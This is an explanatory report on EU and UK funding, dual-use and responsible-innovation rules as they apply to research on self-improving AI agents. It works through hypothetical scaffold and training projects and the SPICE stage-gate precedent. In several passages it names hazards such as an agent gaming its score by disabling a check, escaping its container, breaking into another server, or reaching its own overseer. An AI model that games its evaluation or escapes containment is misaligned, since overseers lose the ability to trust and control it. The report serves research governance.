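UKRI has no general civil-only rule. EPSRC has funded research jointly with the Ministry of Defence, for example in the University Defence Research Collaboration, which studies signal processing. If an arms manufacturer offered the scaffold team its repair jobs, the project would become ineligible for most of Horizon Europe, but not necessarily for EPSRC funding.

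UKRI has requirements on trusted research, the British term for protecting international collaborations from theft, interference and misuse by hostile states. In its 2021 *Trusted Research and Innovation Principles*, UKRI expects the organisations it funds to check whether partners are suitable, to manage who can see sensitive information, and to consider export control and intellectual property before results go to market. A university that is unsure about a partner can also ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team.

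All these measures guard against a person or a state that wants the research. For the scaffold project, they would prompt the university to consider who has accounts on its machines and who employs its visiting researchers, but not what the agent itself can reach. Keeping outsiders out and containing the agent overlap in places, since a network that keeps out a foreign intelligence service may also be harder for an agent to leave. But a team might let its own agent use credentials that it would never give to a visitor.

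The training project shows another limit of trusted research. The university might spend months checking a foreign partner and then publish the weights, which would give the partner's government everything the checks had protected. A sensible research office would ask why the weights should be public. The principles give it grounds to ask, but they don't prohibit open publication.

British policy on dual-use research of concern is narrower. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) and the Medical Research Council (MRC), both part of UKRI, share a 2005 policy with the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Applicants, reviewers and funding panels must all consider whether others could misuse the research to cause harm. This procedure would suit research on self-improving agents quite well, because scientists who know the field would assess the risk. But the policy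 was written for the life sciences, and EPSRC, the council most likely to fund either test project, is not a party to it.

An agent could still come under the policy if it worked on biology. If a team asked BBSRC to fund an agent that improved itself at designing proteins, reviewers would have to consider misuse, but they would consider the self-improvement only as far as it made the biology more dangerous. The policy would not apply if the team asked EPSRC to fund the same self-improvement loop for software repair.

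| Notion | The scaffold project | The training project |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use items (EU and UK lists) | No matching entry; a licence might still be necessary for a particular recipient | No matching entry unless the team trains the successor for a listed purpose |
| Dual-use research of concern (BBSRC and MRC) | Outside the policy | Outside the policy unless the work is in the life sciences |
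| Civil-only rule (Horizon Europe) | Complies | Complies if the team's purpose is civil |

### How the civil-only rule is changing

In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on research with dual-use potential, which set out three options for the period after 2027. The EU could keep the existing arrangement and improve the links between its civil and defence programmes, drop the exclusive civil focus in selected parts of Horizon Europe's successor, or create a separate fund for dual-use research.

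Lawmakers acted sooner than that. The Commission proposed a change to the current programme in April 2025, and Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 5 November, according to Science|Business' *Explained EU dual use and defence funding changes*. The deal became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), dated 19 December. Supporters justified it by citing the war in Ukraine and the trouble small defence companies have raising money.

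The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the change a "targeted exception". It covers only the Accelerator of the European Innovation Council (EIC), which finances young companies with risky products. The Accelerator's ordinary support may now include potential dual-use applications, as long as the project also advances civilian use. Its scheme for larger investments may also support critical defence technologies. The Commission must monitor how both exceptions work.

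The EIC has been able to fund dual-use and defence work since 17 June 2026, when it also opened a €100 million scheme for defence companies, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* (2026). Artificial intelligence is among the eligible fields, with grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*.

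The June 2026 version of the European Commission's model grant agreement reflects the exception. Beneficiaries must now keep an exclusive civil focus "unless provided otherwise in the call conditions". That wording could cover any call, but a call can't override the regulation, so for now the exception applies only to the Accelerator. An applicant to one of the Accelerator's dual-use calls could not truthfully sign the old declaration.

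Neither test project benefits, because a university can't be an Accelerator beneficiary. A company founded to sell the improved scaffold could be one, and could design its product for both software firms and armies. The Council of the European Union's text would exclude a British company from the defence part, which is limited to companies in the EU, Ukraine and certain countries of the European Economic Area. For dual-use work, the Commission may decide call by call which associated countries to admit.

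Lawmakers stated that the exception does not prejudge the negotiations on the EU's next long-term budget, so the rule for the next programme is still open. The Commission's July 2025 proposal for the 2028 to 2034 programme would admit dual-use research much more widely, but the final rule depends on what Parliament and the member states agree. If they accept the proposal, a defence ministry could legitimately take part in a project like the scaffold project and supply the tasks the loop uses to select its agents. Applicants would no longer have to promise that their purpose was civil, and the form would have no question about military use to replace that promise unless the Commission added one.

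## Responsible innovation as UKRI defines it

UKRI asks applicants to consider what their research is for, what it might lead to and who else should have a say, and to adjust the work accordingly. This request is much more open-ended than the list of ethics issues that Horizon Europe applicants work through. UKRI calls the practice responsible innovation, and its engineering council, EPSRC, calls it responsible research and innovation (RRI).

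EPSRC defines responsible innovation as a process for promoting science and innovation that are "socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest". It wants researchers to explore the purposes and effects of their research early on and with other people, because the purposes are often ambiguous and the effects unpredictable. UKRI's *Responsible innovation*, last updated in July 2026, lists three aims for the process: to avoid unintended harm, to reduce barriers to the spread and adoption of research, and to realise the full benefits of research.

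The first two aims conflict in the training project. Publishing the successor's weights would remove nearly every barrier to using it, including for people who want to do harm. UKRI doesn't rank the aims, so a team could cite the definition to justify either publishing the weights for access or withholding them for safety.

### Ethics approval, risk assessment and public engagement

Responsible innovation overlaps with several more familiar practices, including research ethics. *An Introduction to Responsible Research & Innovation* (Alfred, 2025) describes research ethics as governing work that involves or affects humans, animals or the environment. A research ethics committee decides whether a study may go ahead. EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* warns researchers not to confuse research ethics with responsible innovation, since a project can have ethical approval and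 still fail to win public acceptance. Responsible innovation also applies to work that may never go before a committee, such as the scaffold project.

EPSRC includes risk and regulation in responsible innovation but also expects researchers to examine a project's aims. A risk assessment usually takes those aims as given and lists what could go wrong in pursuing them. For the scaffold project, it would cover a failure of the container. Under responsible innovation, researchers could also discuss whether it is a good idea to build coding agents that their own makers can't explain.

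Responsible innovation includes public engagement, which Alfred takes to mean, in this context, research done in consultation with the public, where people outside the team contribute to its design. A public lecture by the scaffold team about its finished agent would not count as engagement in this sense, because the audience could no longer influence the experiment.

EPSRC's healthcare advice also presents early dialogue as a way to prevent a public backlash, which could make research harder and lead to restrictive laws. The first consideration it lists for researchers is whether their topic might be controversial. Controversy is a poor guide to the hazards of self-improving agents. An agent that games its score on a university server may cause no controversy, because people outside the team will not hear of it.

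### From four dimensions to four verbs

The British framework goes back to *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013), which proposed four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity (examining one's own purposes and assumptions), inclusion and responsiveness. Stilgoe and his colleagues developed these partly by working with a publicly funded project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. They wrote for the UK research councils but argued that the framework had wider relevance, and none of its dimensions is tied to a particular science.

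Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues admit in their chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity" in concept and practice. EPSRC committed itself to the framework in October 2013 but used verbs instead of abstract nouns: anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA).

To *anticipate*, researchers describe and analyse the effects their work might have, intended or not. EPSRC tells them to explore possibilities that might otherwise receive little discussion, rather than try to predict the future. ORBIT, which trains researchers in responsible innovation, includes scenarios and the analysis of misuse cases among the methods for this in *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers*.

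To *reflect*, researchers examine their own purposes, motives and assumptions, and what they don't know. Alfred suggests asking whether the research could be done differently and whether the team has enough expertise.

Researchers *engage* by opening these questions to people outside the team. ORBIT distinguishes four levels of engagement (consult, involve, collaborate and empower) and advises researchers to choose the one that fits the decision.

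To *act*, researchers use what they have learned to change the research, which can include changing its aims, design and outputs, and who receives the results. ORBIT warns that without this step the other three leave only "an audit trail". Researchers are meant to repeat the cycle as the project develops, and EPSRC expects them to report any concerns that emerge to EPSRC and their universities.

ORBIT's "4P" extension applies each verb to a project's process, product, purpose and people, which gives 16 points to work through. "Process" is useful for research on self-improving agents because much of the hazard arises while the experiment is running.

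PAS 440 is a British Standards Institution guidance standard for companies. It combines two principles. The precautionary principle applies to potentially dangerous innovations with uncertain effects, and under the innovation principle policymakers also weigh how much innovation a rule would prevent. The standard would be relevant to a company founded to sell the improved scaffold.

### AREA applied to the scaffold project

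A careful team would begin with the wider effects that EPSRC mentions. If the agent works well, it could take over some of paid programmers' work. If it works less well than its score suggests, people might install faulty repairs in software that others rely on. The team would then consider the experiment itself. A version of the agent might raise its score by disabling a check, or exploit an unnoticed weakness in the container. For each possibility, the team would write down what signs to look for in the logs.

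Reflection might start with the scoring formula. Robeyns and colleagues gave half the weight in their formula to low cost and speed, and any such choice determines which changes count as improvements. A team that counts only solved tasks assumes that a repair is good if it passes the tests. The team might also admit that it chose its benchmark because other papers use it and a high score is easy to publish. That motive is ordinary, but it gives the team a reason not to look too closely at how the agent got its score.

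The team has several useful people to engage:

- *Maintainers of the open-source projects in the benchmark.* They know what a good repair looks like and would have to deal with automated ones. They might say that they reject long patches nobody can follow, even when these pass every test.
- *The university's computer security staff.* They know what else runs on the same machines, and somebody may need to reach them at night while the loop is running.
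- *Another research group.* Its members could try to cheat the scoring program before the agent does.
- *Programmers.* The team needn't organise its own consultation, because UKRI already lists a study of tech employees' views and a citizens' forum on AI among its examples of good practice.

If the maintainers asked for readable patches, the team could make readability part of the score. This might also slow the drift away from code that people understand. The team could keep its monitoring program out of the agent's reach, which the Bristol team did not do with its overseer. Before deciding whether to publish, it could run the final scaffold with the strongest model it can get, since other users will probably do the same.

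Almost all of this has to happen before the first round. In its healthcare advice, EPSRC tells researchers to consider when engagement can influence the direction of their work. A workshop in the second year of a three-year project may be early enough, but if a loop runs for two weeks, the team must hold its meetings beforehand or build pauses into the run.

### AREA applied to the training project

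Nobody can say how capable the successor will be, so EPSRC's distinction between exploring and predicting is helpful. The team could consider three outcomes. The successor might be worse than models already available, in which case its release would matter little. It might be about as good, and add a little to what people can already do. Or it might be better than any public model at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. Before training starts, the team needs to decide which tests would tell these outcomes apart and what it would do in each case, but it doesn't need to know which is most likely.

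It would also have to anticipate effects during training, when the agent has internet access. The agent might overload a small website with requests or collect personal data no one asked for.

If the team reflected on its plans, it would soon question the two features that make this project more hazardous than the other one, the release of the weights and the agent's access to the live internet. The team does not need to publish the weights to find out whether an agent can train a better successor. Publication lets other researchers check the result and gives people a free model. These are good reasons, but they are separate from the experiment, and the team may find that it planned the release mainly because academics usually publish. It could also ask whether the agent needs the live internet or whether the team chose that because it was easier to set up.

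Engagement is harder here because a published model could affect almost anyone. The team could invite independent testers, specialists who defend organisations against attacks, and groups likely to suffer from misuse, such as people who face online harassment. It would also have to choose among ORBIT's levels. If it only consults these people, it can still publish over their objections, whereas empowering them could mean giving an outside panel the final decision on release.

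The changes could be large. The team might train a successor for only one narrow task, as in the work on satellite images, and still learn whether the method works. It might give vetted researchers access first, or keep the weights private. These options must still be open when the team acts. If the application promised public weights as the project's main result, the team would find it awkward to withhold them later, whatever the panel advised.

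### How thin an answer could be

A less careful scaffold team could write something like this:

> The project develops a coding agent in a secure container. It involves no human participants or personal data. The team is committed to the AREA principles, will discuss ethical issues at its monthly meetings and will share its results openly. Because the research is at an early stage, it would be premature to consider its wider impacts in detail.

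The invented team's answer is hard to fault under EPSRC's text, and every sentence of it might be sincere. EPSRC "does not wish to be prescriptive" about how researchers practise responsible innovation, but it recommends that they all show awareness of and commitment to its principles. The team does so in one sentence. Nothing in the answer shows that the agent rewrites itself. The whole run could also start and finish between two of the promised monthly meetings, although that schedule sounds reasonable.

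The last sentence relies on EPSRC's statement that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted". This exception covers only *detailed* consideration, and in other areas EPSRC may highly recommend or even require a responsible innovation approach. EPSRC doesn't list which areas fall into either group, so the team has to make the first judgement about its own project.

The exception makes sense for a mathematician who proves a theorem about networks, because any application may be decades away and a page of speculation would help no one. It doesn't suit research on self-improving agents. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma: early on, people can still change a technology but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, change has become difficult. A self-improvement loop can shorten the time between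 these two stages to a fortnight, which leaves hardly any time when an assessment would be neither premature nor too late.

The training team would find the thin answer harder to defend, because it plans to release a product and can't say it is too early to think about the release. It could instead present the release as a strength, citing UKRI's aim of lowering barriers to adoption.

Application forms can be stricter than the framework. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a call for research on explainable AI that closes on 20 October 2026, includes a question on ethics and RRI. Applicants must show that they have identified the relevant considerations in both the topic and the conduct of the project, and that they will manage them throughout. They must also explain how they will minimise unintended effects "such as research misuse or accidental harm" or, if they see no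 issues, explain why.

The phrase "accidental harm" is useful for this kind of research because it plainly covers a faulty rewrite that destroys another group's data, and arguably an agent that breaks out of its container, since no person intended that. The Commission's definition of misuse covers such cases only if read generously. But UKRI's question doesn't require the scaffold team to mention self-modification, so the team could reply that its container prevents accidents. Assessors would then have to notice the omission and mark the answer down.

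### The argument over an open framework

Supporters of an open framework can argue that it stays relevant as technology changes. EPSRC adopted its framework in 2013, long before anyone built an agent from a large language model, and it applies to such agents without amendment because it concerns purposes and uncertainty in general. The examples in the Commission's 2021 AI checklist already look dated. Applicants may also assume they have finished once they reach the end of a list.

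EPSRC tried the narrower approach around 2009, in a call on using nanoscience to capture carbon from the air. Applicants had to submit a risk register that identified environmental, health and social impacts, appraised each risk, estimated the uncertainty and named the person accountable for managing it. Most of the answers were as narrow as the request, and none discussed the purposes of the research. This helped persuade the framework's designers that box-ticking would not work.

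The main objection is that an open framework doesn't require anyone to name a particular hazard, so what a team writes depends on what it already knows. A team that has read about the Darwin Gödel Machine may write a page on agents gaming the score, but one that hasn't may write about the electricity its computers use and still have anticipated impacts, as EPSRC asked.

Engagement can correct for a team's ignorance if it includes outsiders who know what the team doesn't. But the team chooses the outsiders, and it has no reason to invite an expert on a hazard it has never heard of. EPSRC lets applicants request money for training, extra expertise and meetings, so cost is no excuse, but they still have to work out which expertise they lack.

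The 2009 pilot is also weaker evidence against lists than it first appears. EPSRC had asked only about risks, so applicants had little reason to discuss their motives. The register did make them think about wider impacts and name an accountable person, and a few also proposed public engagement. For the scaffold project, naming the person who will stop the run and the conditions for stopping it would be more useful than several paragraphs on motivation. The training project needs the broader discussion more, because its greatest hazard comes from the decision to publish, which applicants might take for granted when filling in a risk register.

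It is probably better for a funder to ask both an open question and a few specific ones. The open question can bring out hazards that no official foresaw, and the specific ones can make sure that applicants address known hazards. The specific questions would go out of date, but the funder can revise them, and applicants would still have to answer the open question in the meantime.

### Guidance for particular fields, and for AI

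UKRI already supplements its general approach with guidance for some fields. Its *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* covers considering alternative approaches, sharing findings responsibly, and holding public dialogue before and during the research. All three would suit the training project if adapted from biology to AI. UKRI has also published guidance on national security and defence research, which its general page on responsible innovation mentions near the top.

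It does not appear to have issued similar guidance for AI in 2025 or 2026. EPSRC updated its framework page on 20 January 2026 without mentioning AI, and kept the 2013 definition and four verbs. UKRI updated its general page in July. That page lists public dialogues on AI but gives no instructions for people who build it.

The nearest thing to a requirement for research on self-improving agents is a commitment in UKRI's first dedicated AI strategy, which the OECD dates to February 2026. In it, UKRI names alignment and malicious use among the issues it must take into account, and plans to invest "at scale" in the research behind new AI systems, including agents. UKRI also promises to help the AI projects it funds to develop AI responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate", but doesn't say which projects would have to use them.

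In its delivery plan for 2026 to 2027, UKRI schedules the first work under the strategy and aims to give at least 90% of the doctoral students it funds access to relevant AI training. If this training covers agents that change their own code, it could teach a scaffold team about gaming the score before the team writes its application. Training limited to bias, privacy and consent would not help the team write about its own experiment.

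## What makes responsible innovation binding on a UK project

EPSRC's framework can affect a grant only through the application form, the terms of the award and the procedures of the university that holds the grant, because publishing a framework on a website does not make it binding.

### The question in the application

UKRI asks applicants to most of its schemes to describe "the ethical or RRI implications and issues relating to the proposed work". The question in the call on explainable AI closely follows the standard text in UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, last updated on 24 September 2026, including the phrase about accidental harm. Under the standard text, assessors also look for an evaluation of the project's wider implications and plans to increase its benefits.

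A separate question, new in 2026, is "how could your research be misused and what mitigations are you putting in place". UKRI's definition of misuse risk expressly includes harm "through accidental release", which the Commission's definition covers only through an example. UKRI has pathogens in mind, but on an ordinary reading the phrase also covers an agent that gets out of its container. Applicants must consider their research tools as well as their intended outputs, so the scaffold team can't limit its answer to the version it plans to publish.

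However, applicants can mark the misuse question as not relevant to their project. UKRI gives a study of a disease or a toxin as its example, and refers only life scientists to a detailed policy. A scaffold team that repairs Python libraries could skip the question in good faith. The other follow-up questions in this part of the form cover animals, human participants in health research and genetically modified organisms, and neither test project involves any of these.

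### How much a weak answer costs

The University of Reading tells its researchers in *Ethics and responsible research* that UKRI applications "will be scored" on this subject. A weak answer can therefore lower an application's score, and in a close competition that could lose it the grant. But UKRI's core guidance sets no minimum mark for the answer, so an application with strong science could presumably be funded despite a poor one. Schemes also differ in what they score. In one round of the Innovation Funding Service's *Future Leaders Fellowships*, assessors mark each scored question from 1 to 10 and do not review the unscored ones.

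Under UKRI's guidance, assessors judge the ethics answer together with the method and the team's skills. This gives the UK arrangement one advantage over Horizon Europe's for research on self-improving agents, because an assessor who builds agents could see that a container is weak and mark the project down on ethics or method. But the same assessor may regard self-modification as routine and ethics as someone else's subject.

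Applicants could also lose marks for being candid about risks. In its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, UKRI promises that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions", provided the applicant has suitable safeguards. This applies to all of UKRI's councils, including EPSRC, but only for work involving biology or medicine. A team developing an agent scaffold has no such written assurance if it discloses that the agent might game its score.

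### The terms of the award

A university awarded a grant must accept UKRI's standard terms, whose current version dates from 1 April 2026. The terms don't mention responsible innovation by name, but they require the university to carry out the project in line with "all applicable ethical, legal and regulatory requirements". If the university breaks the terms, UKRI can suspend, terminate or recover the grant. It isn't obvious that EPSRC's responsible innovation framework counts as an ethical requirement, since EPSRC says it doesn't wish to be prescriptive.

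A more useful condition, added in April 2026, requires universities to have appropriate risk management procedures for individual projects and lets UKRI ask to see them at any point. If the scaffold team had no plan for stopping the loop, UKRI could treat that as a breach without deciding whether the team had reflected enough. But an official would have to think to ask during the two-week run.

UKRI can also add specific conditions to an award. For biological research with a misuse risk, it may require a formal risk assessment before work starts, make funding conditional on a safety committee's review, or reserve the right to follow up during the project. One of its examples of such research is "AI-driven experimental design without human intervention" in work on pathogens or toxins. UKRI has already recognised an AI system's independence as part of a hazard, though only in this field. The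 standard terms would allow EPSRC to attach similar conditions to a software project.

Answers about trusted research affect the terms of an award more directly. UKRI staff assess them before making the award and can require extra controls for projects they consider higher risk. Applicants must say which areas of the National Security and Investment Act their project relates to, and AI is one of the Act's areas. The training project might therefore get close attention, but from people concerned mainly with theft and foreign interference.

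### The university's own approval

Under the standard terms, the university must ensure that ethical issues are "identified and brought to the attention of the relevant approval or regulatory body". Work that needs approval can't begin without it, but the clause depends on such a body existing. If the university's ethics committee reviews only research with people, personal data or animals, the scaffold team can fairly say that no relevant body exists.

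In its guidance on the terms, UKRI tells universities to interpret ethical issues broadly, and includes dual use and "research of concern" among them. Universities should have clear processes for considering dual-use risks "wherever and whenever they emerge", and should monitor projects where they find such risks. UKRI suggests convening a group with scientific, security and ethics expertise, which could review the scaffold project properly. But the passage comes under health and safety, just after a paragraph on pathogens, where a computer science department is unlikely to look for it.

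UKRI leaves the details to universities, and some universities leave them to their researchers. Newcastle University's *RRI Self Assessment Tool* says that researchers should think about their responsibilities to society, but the university "does not wish to be prescriptive", a phrase from EPSRC, about how they do so. Universities also distribute some of UKRI's money through Impact Acceleration Accounts (IAAs), which help to put research results to use. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Research and Innovation Guidance for IAA Applicants* calls responsible innovation an important component of these awards. If the scaffold team applied for a small IAA grant to turn its agent into a product, its own university might be the only body to read its answer about responsible innovation.

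### What the team must report

The university must consult UKRI about significant changes that may affect the progress or delivery of the project. Examples in the guidance include adding a work package, changing the fundamental research question and failing to get ethics approval. An agent rewriting its tools is not any of these changes. Some design changes that affect a project's ethics need UKRI's approval in advance, but only in research with animals or human participants.

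No standard term plainly requires the university to report that an agent has left its container. The university would have to report a breach of export control, a formal investigation of misconduct or an accident that falls under health and safety law. If an agent broke into another department's server, that might be none of these, although a cautious university would tell UKRI anyway. In its framework, EPSRC expects researchers to report concerns, but the standard terms do not include this expectation.

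UKRI has additional requirements for the life sciences. Grant holders must tell it about unanticipated misuse risks, and researchers must consider seeking new approval if an organism gains novel properties during the study. Applying the same rule to software would address the problem of drift in self-improving agents quite well.

UKRI enforces its routine paperwork more automatically than its ethics rules. It recovers 20% of what a project spent if the final expenditure statement has not arrived within three months of the end of the grant, and everything if it has not arrived within six. UKRI only "reserves the right" to act on a failure of ethics.

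UKRI's powers are broader than the Commission's, but its standard contract is less specific. UKRI can terminate a grant "at any time, subject to reasonable notice", and can change its standard terms for projects already under way. But under Horizon Europe, the ethics self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, and an assessment panel can add requirements with fixed dates. UKRI defines its terms as the whole agreement, and they don't mention the applicant's answer on responsible innovation. A UK team that ignored promises it made in that answer might therefore not be in breach, unless a specific condition repeated them.

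### SPICE and its stage gate

The strongest precedent for a binding form of responsible innovation predates EPSRC's framework. In 2010 three research councils, including EPSRC, funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), the geoengineering project that Stilgoe and his colleagues worked with. Its researchers, led by Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

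Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but one part was a field trial. A helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose while a pump sent water through it. Parkhill and Pidgeon describe this as a scaled-down version of a 20 km high design, meant to test the engineering rather than the cooling. The water was harmless, but people objected to what the trial might lead to.

On the advice of peer reviewers, EPSRC held back the money for the trial until the team had passed a stage gate. An independent panel would examine the plans and recommend whether the trial should go ahead, and on what conditions. Slides published by the National Academies in the United States list its members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. The panel had five criteria, according to Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *Developing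 a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013):

1. The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable.
2. The trial complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. The team has described applications and impacts, and has set up ways to review them.
5. The team has identified ways to understand the views of the public and stakeholders.

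An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two. The other three concern the purpose of the research and who has a say in it.

In 2011 EPSRC delayed the trial after the panel advised a postponement. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported that the delay was meant to be short, but that winter weather would make it difficult to fly the balloon before spring. The decision also followed a petition by 60 organisations asking the government to cancel the tests. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called the project "the Trojan Hose". Almost all the members of the public who discussed the project at length were willing to let the trial proceed, though very few were comfortable with the technology it was meant to prepare for.

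In 2012 the team cancelled the trial without having flown the balloon, and continued with the laboratory work and the modelling. UKRI's predecessors therefore held back one part of the project without terminating the grant.

### What ended the trial

Accounts of the cancellation differ, and several come from people with a stake in how it is explained. *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study submitted to the REF, the national assessment of university research, says that applying the framework led to the trial's withdrawal. Universities submitted such case studies to show that their research had made a difference, so they had reason to claim as much influence as they could.

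Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer who worked on the balloon, told Physics World (*Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*): "They've taken a very long time and we've decided we've had enough of waiting." He also said that the team couldn't spend EPSRC's money on something EPSRC had told it not to do. On his account, the stage gate stopped the trial through delay and never reached a refusal.

The other main cause was a patent on the apparatus that SPICE planned to use. Hunt had filed it with a Cambridge colleague and a consultant before anyone proposed the project. Nobody accused them of wrongdoing, but some team members feared that opponents would say the researchers stood to profit. Nature reported the decision under the headline *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*. The Bassetti Foundation, which promotes responsible innovation, adds that the team cited regulatory problems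 too, and stresses that the team itself decided to cancel.

The gate best explains why the trial didn't take place in 2011. Without it, the team would have had the money and would probably have flown the balloon before winter. The patent and the unsettled rules help explain why the team gave up in 2012 instead of waiting longer. No one can say whether the panel would eventually have approved the trial. None of the panel's five criteria covered financial interests, and the patent came to light while someone was preparing a presentation.

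The gate was also introduced late. Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen, two of the framework's designers, reviewed the process in Nature in November 2011. The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), the blog of SPICE's leader, quotes their view that the framework should have existed before the project was conceived. They also thought nobody should have announced the test date until the team had met the criteria.

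### A stage gate for the training project

In the training project, a team can't easily undo putting the agent online or publishing the successor's weights. Each step needs its own gate, because the panel can't judge the successor before it exists. SPICE's criteria can be applied at both gates.

| SPICE criterion | Before the agent goes online | Before the team publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
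| Risks | A rehearsal on stored web pages; limits on the agent's accounts and spending; a named person who can stop the run | Outside testers compare the successor with public models on dangerous skills, against limits set before training |
| Regulations | Data protection and copyright in what the agent collects | The same for the weights, and export control |
| Communication | The public description states that an agent designs the training | The team publishes the test results, including the bad ones |
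| Applications and impacts | What the successor should and shouldn't be able to do | Likely uses and misuses, and who will watch for them |
| Public and stakeholder views | Security specialists and website owners comment on the plan | People likely to suffer from misuse comment on the release |

The panel should also ask who stands to gain, since SPICE's panel did not. A team member who is founding a company to sell the successor has a reason to hurry its release. At least one member of the panel needs experience of training language models, or the panel will have to rely on the team's account of the risks.

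SPICE's gate worked because EPSRC controlled money that the team needed. Control over funding could work again at the first gate, since the training run needs computing time, but not at the second, because publishing weights costs almost nothing. To delay publication, EPSRC would need a specific award condition forbidding it until the panel has reported. EPSRC could also withhold a later payment, as UKRI's terms let it change the payment schedule at its discretion.

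Delay would do less damage than it did to SPICE, because software doesn't depend on the weather. But the successor would lose its novelty within months, and a team that heard nothing might lose patience, as Hunt's did. EPSRC should therefore set a date for the panel's answer. The application shouldn't promise a release date, for the reason Macnaghten and Owen gave about the balloon.

### Whether the framework changes research

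SPICE shows that responsible innovation can alter a project when a funder makes money conditional on it, but it is weak evidence for what happens in an ordinary grant. The trial was outdoors, controversial and easy to postpone, and social scientists worked alongside the team. The same people helped to design the framework, took part in the project and later evaluated both. Neither test project would lead 60 organisations to sign a petition, and nobody outside the university would see the scaffold project.

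The recent changes are too new to have produced results. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* announced the misuse question as a way to help applicants meet the revised policy for biology. Perez Vallejos (2025), in *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes*, reported that the two councils would guide reviewers to assess how applicants identify and address misuse. This should improve the written answers, but it is unclear whether it will change what happens in the laboratory.

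Surveys of grant holders can't settle the matter either. A survey can measure whether researchers have heard of the framework, whether they approve of it and what they say they did in response. Those who care about the subject are more likely to reply, and few people will report that they wrote a paragraph to satisfy the form and then forgot it. Even an honest researcher who changed a design may not know whether the change would have happened without the framework.

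UKRI could get better evidence from the projects. It holds the applications, so it could compare what teams promised with what they did, across calls that scored the ethics answer and calls that did not. The comparison would be unusually easy for a self-improving agent because the archive of versions records every change, so an auditor could check whether the team stopped the loop when its application said it would.

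## Which self-improving agent projects public money covers

The scaffold project and the training project are hypothetical. Horizon Europe's and UKRI's conditions matter in practice only if these funders pay for such research, and there is little public evidence that they do.

### What published papers acknowledge

Robeyns and colleagues name no funder in the main text of their paper on the Bristol coding agent, the obvious British candidate for UKRI money, and no acknowledgements come before the references. They report what the run cost but not who paid for it. One of the three authors works for a company, iGent AI, and another gives a company e-mail address. UKRI supports many doctoral students through grants to universities, so public money may have paid a stipend that the paper doesn't mention. But nothing in the paper links the work to a particular grant, so there is no sign that anyone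 answered UKRI's responsible innovation question about it.

The paper has a safety section. Besides letting people watch the agent, Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that the loop can check each version before that version does the next rewrite. Their own benchmarks mainly measured ability. The researchers expected the work to cause no significant direct harm to society.

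The clearest case of European public money is a newer system from Cambridge, described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). It rewrites its own code much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but some of the evaluators that score the agents also evolve. At set checkpoints, a new evaluator replaces the old one if it does better on examples with known correct answers. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed evaluators.

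Six funders supported the work, and UKRI was not among them. NVIDIA, Google and the Foresight Institute, which gave an AI safety grant, are companies or private bodies. The other three are the European Research Council, through a project called REDIAL; the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, through a research chair; and SPRIND, the German government's agency for disruptive innovation.

REDIAL won its grant for a different purpose. CORDIS's *Improving deep learning research efficiency*, the project's entry in the EU's public database of research projects, lists a Starting Grant from a 2018 call under Horizon 2020. The aim was to reduce the computing power, memory and energy that deep learning needs, and the objective doesn't mention agents. The project's public report for September 2023 to February 2025, CORDIS's *Re-thinking Efficiency in Deep Learning under Accelerators and commodity and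 processors*, describes progress in fitting models onto very small chips and in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The report's plans for the rest of the project cover hardware and moving data more efficiently, and it doesn't mention self-improving agents.

The link between the grant and the paper is probably cost. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports an experiment in which an open model did much of the search alongside a commercial one, which cut the cost of search tokens by a factor of about 13. A grant for cheaper deep learning can reasonably support that, and nothing suggests that the team broke a rule. But the experts who reviewed REDIAL's ethics had no reason to consider an agent that rewrites itself. The subject wasn't on the form either, since the AI heading was added only with Horizon Europe.

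In the ethics statement published with their paper, Iacob and colleagues warn that automated writers could flood journals with generated articles and that automated reviewers could replace human judgement. They say they submitted none of the generated papers and, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, that the work involved no human subjects or personal data. They do not discuss containing the agents or drift, although this design lets the standard for a good agent change during the run. For DeepSWE, the team also used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not released when the university announced the work in July, so no reviewer of any earlier grant could have assessed that combination.

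The European Research Council has funded research on learning to learn since before language-model agents existed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine, held a Horizon 2020 grant for neural networks that learn algorithms. Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg won a Horizon Europe grant, *Deep Learning 2.0*, for systems that learn to make design choices engineers now make by hand. Such work automates part of AI development, but it doesn't require an agent that has a command line and edits its own program, so the hazards of an agent acting outside a test environment mostly don't arise.

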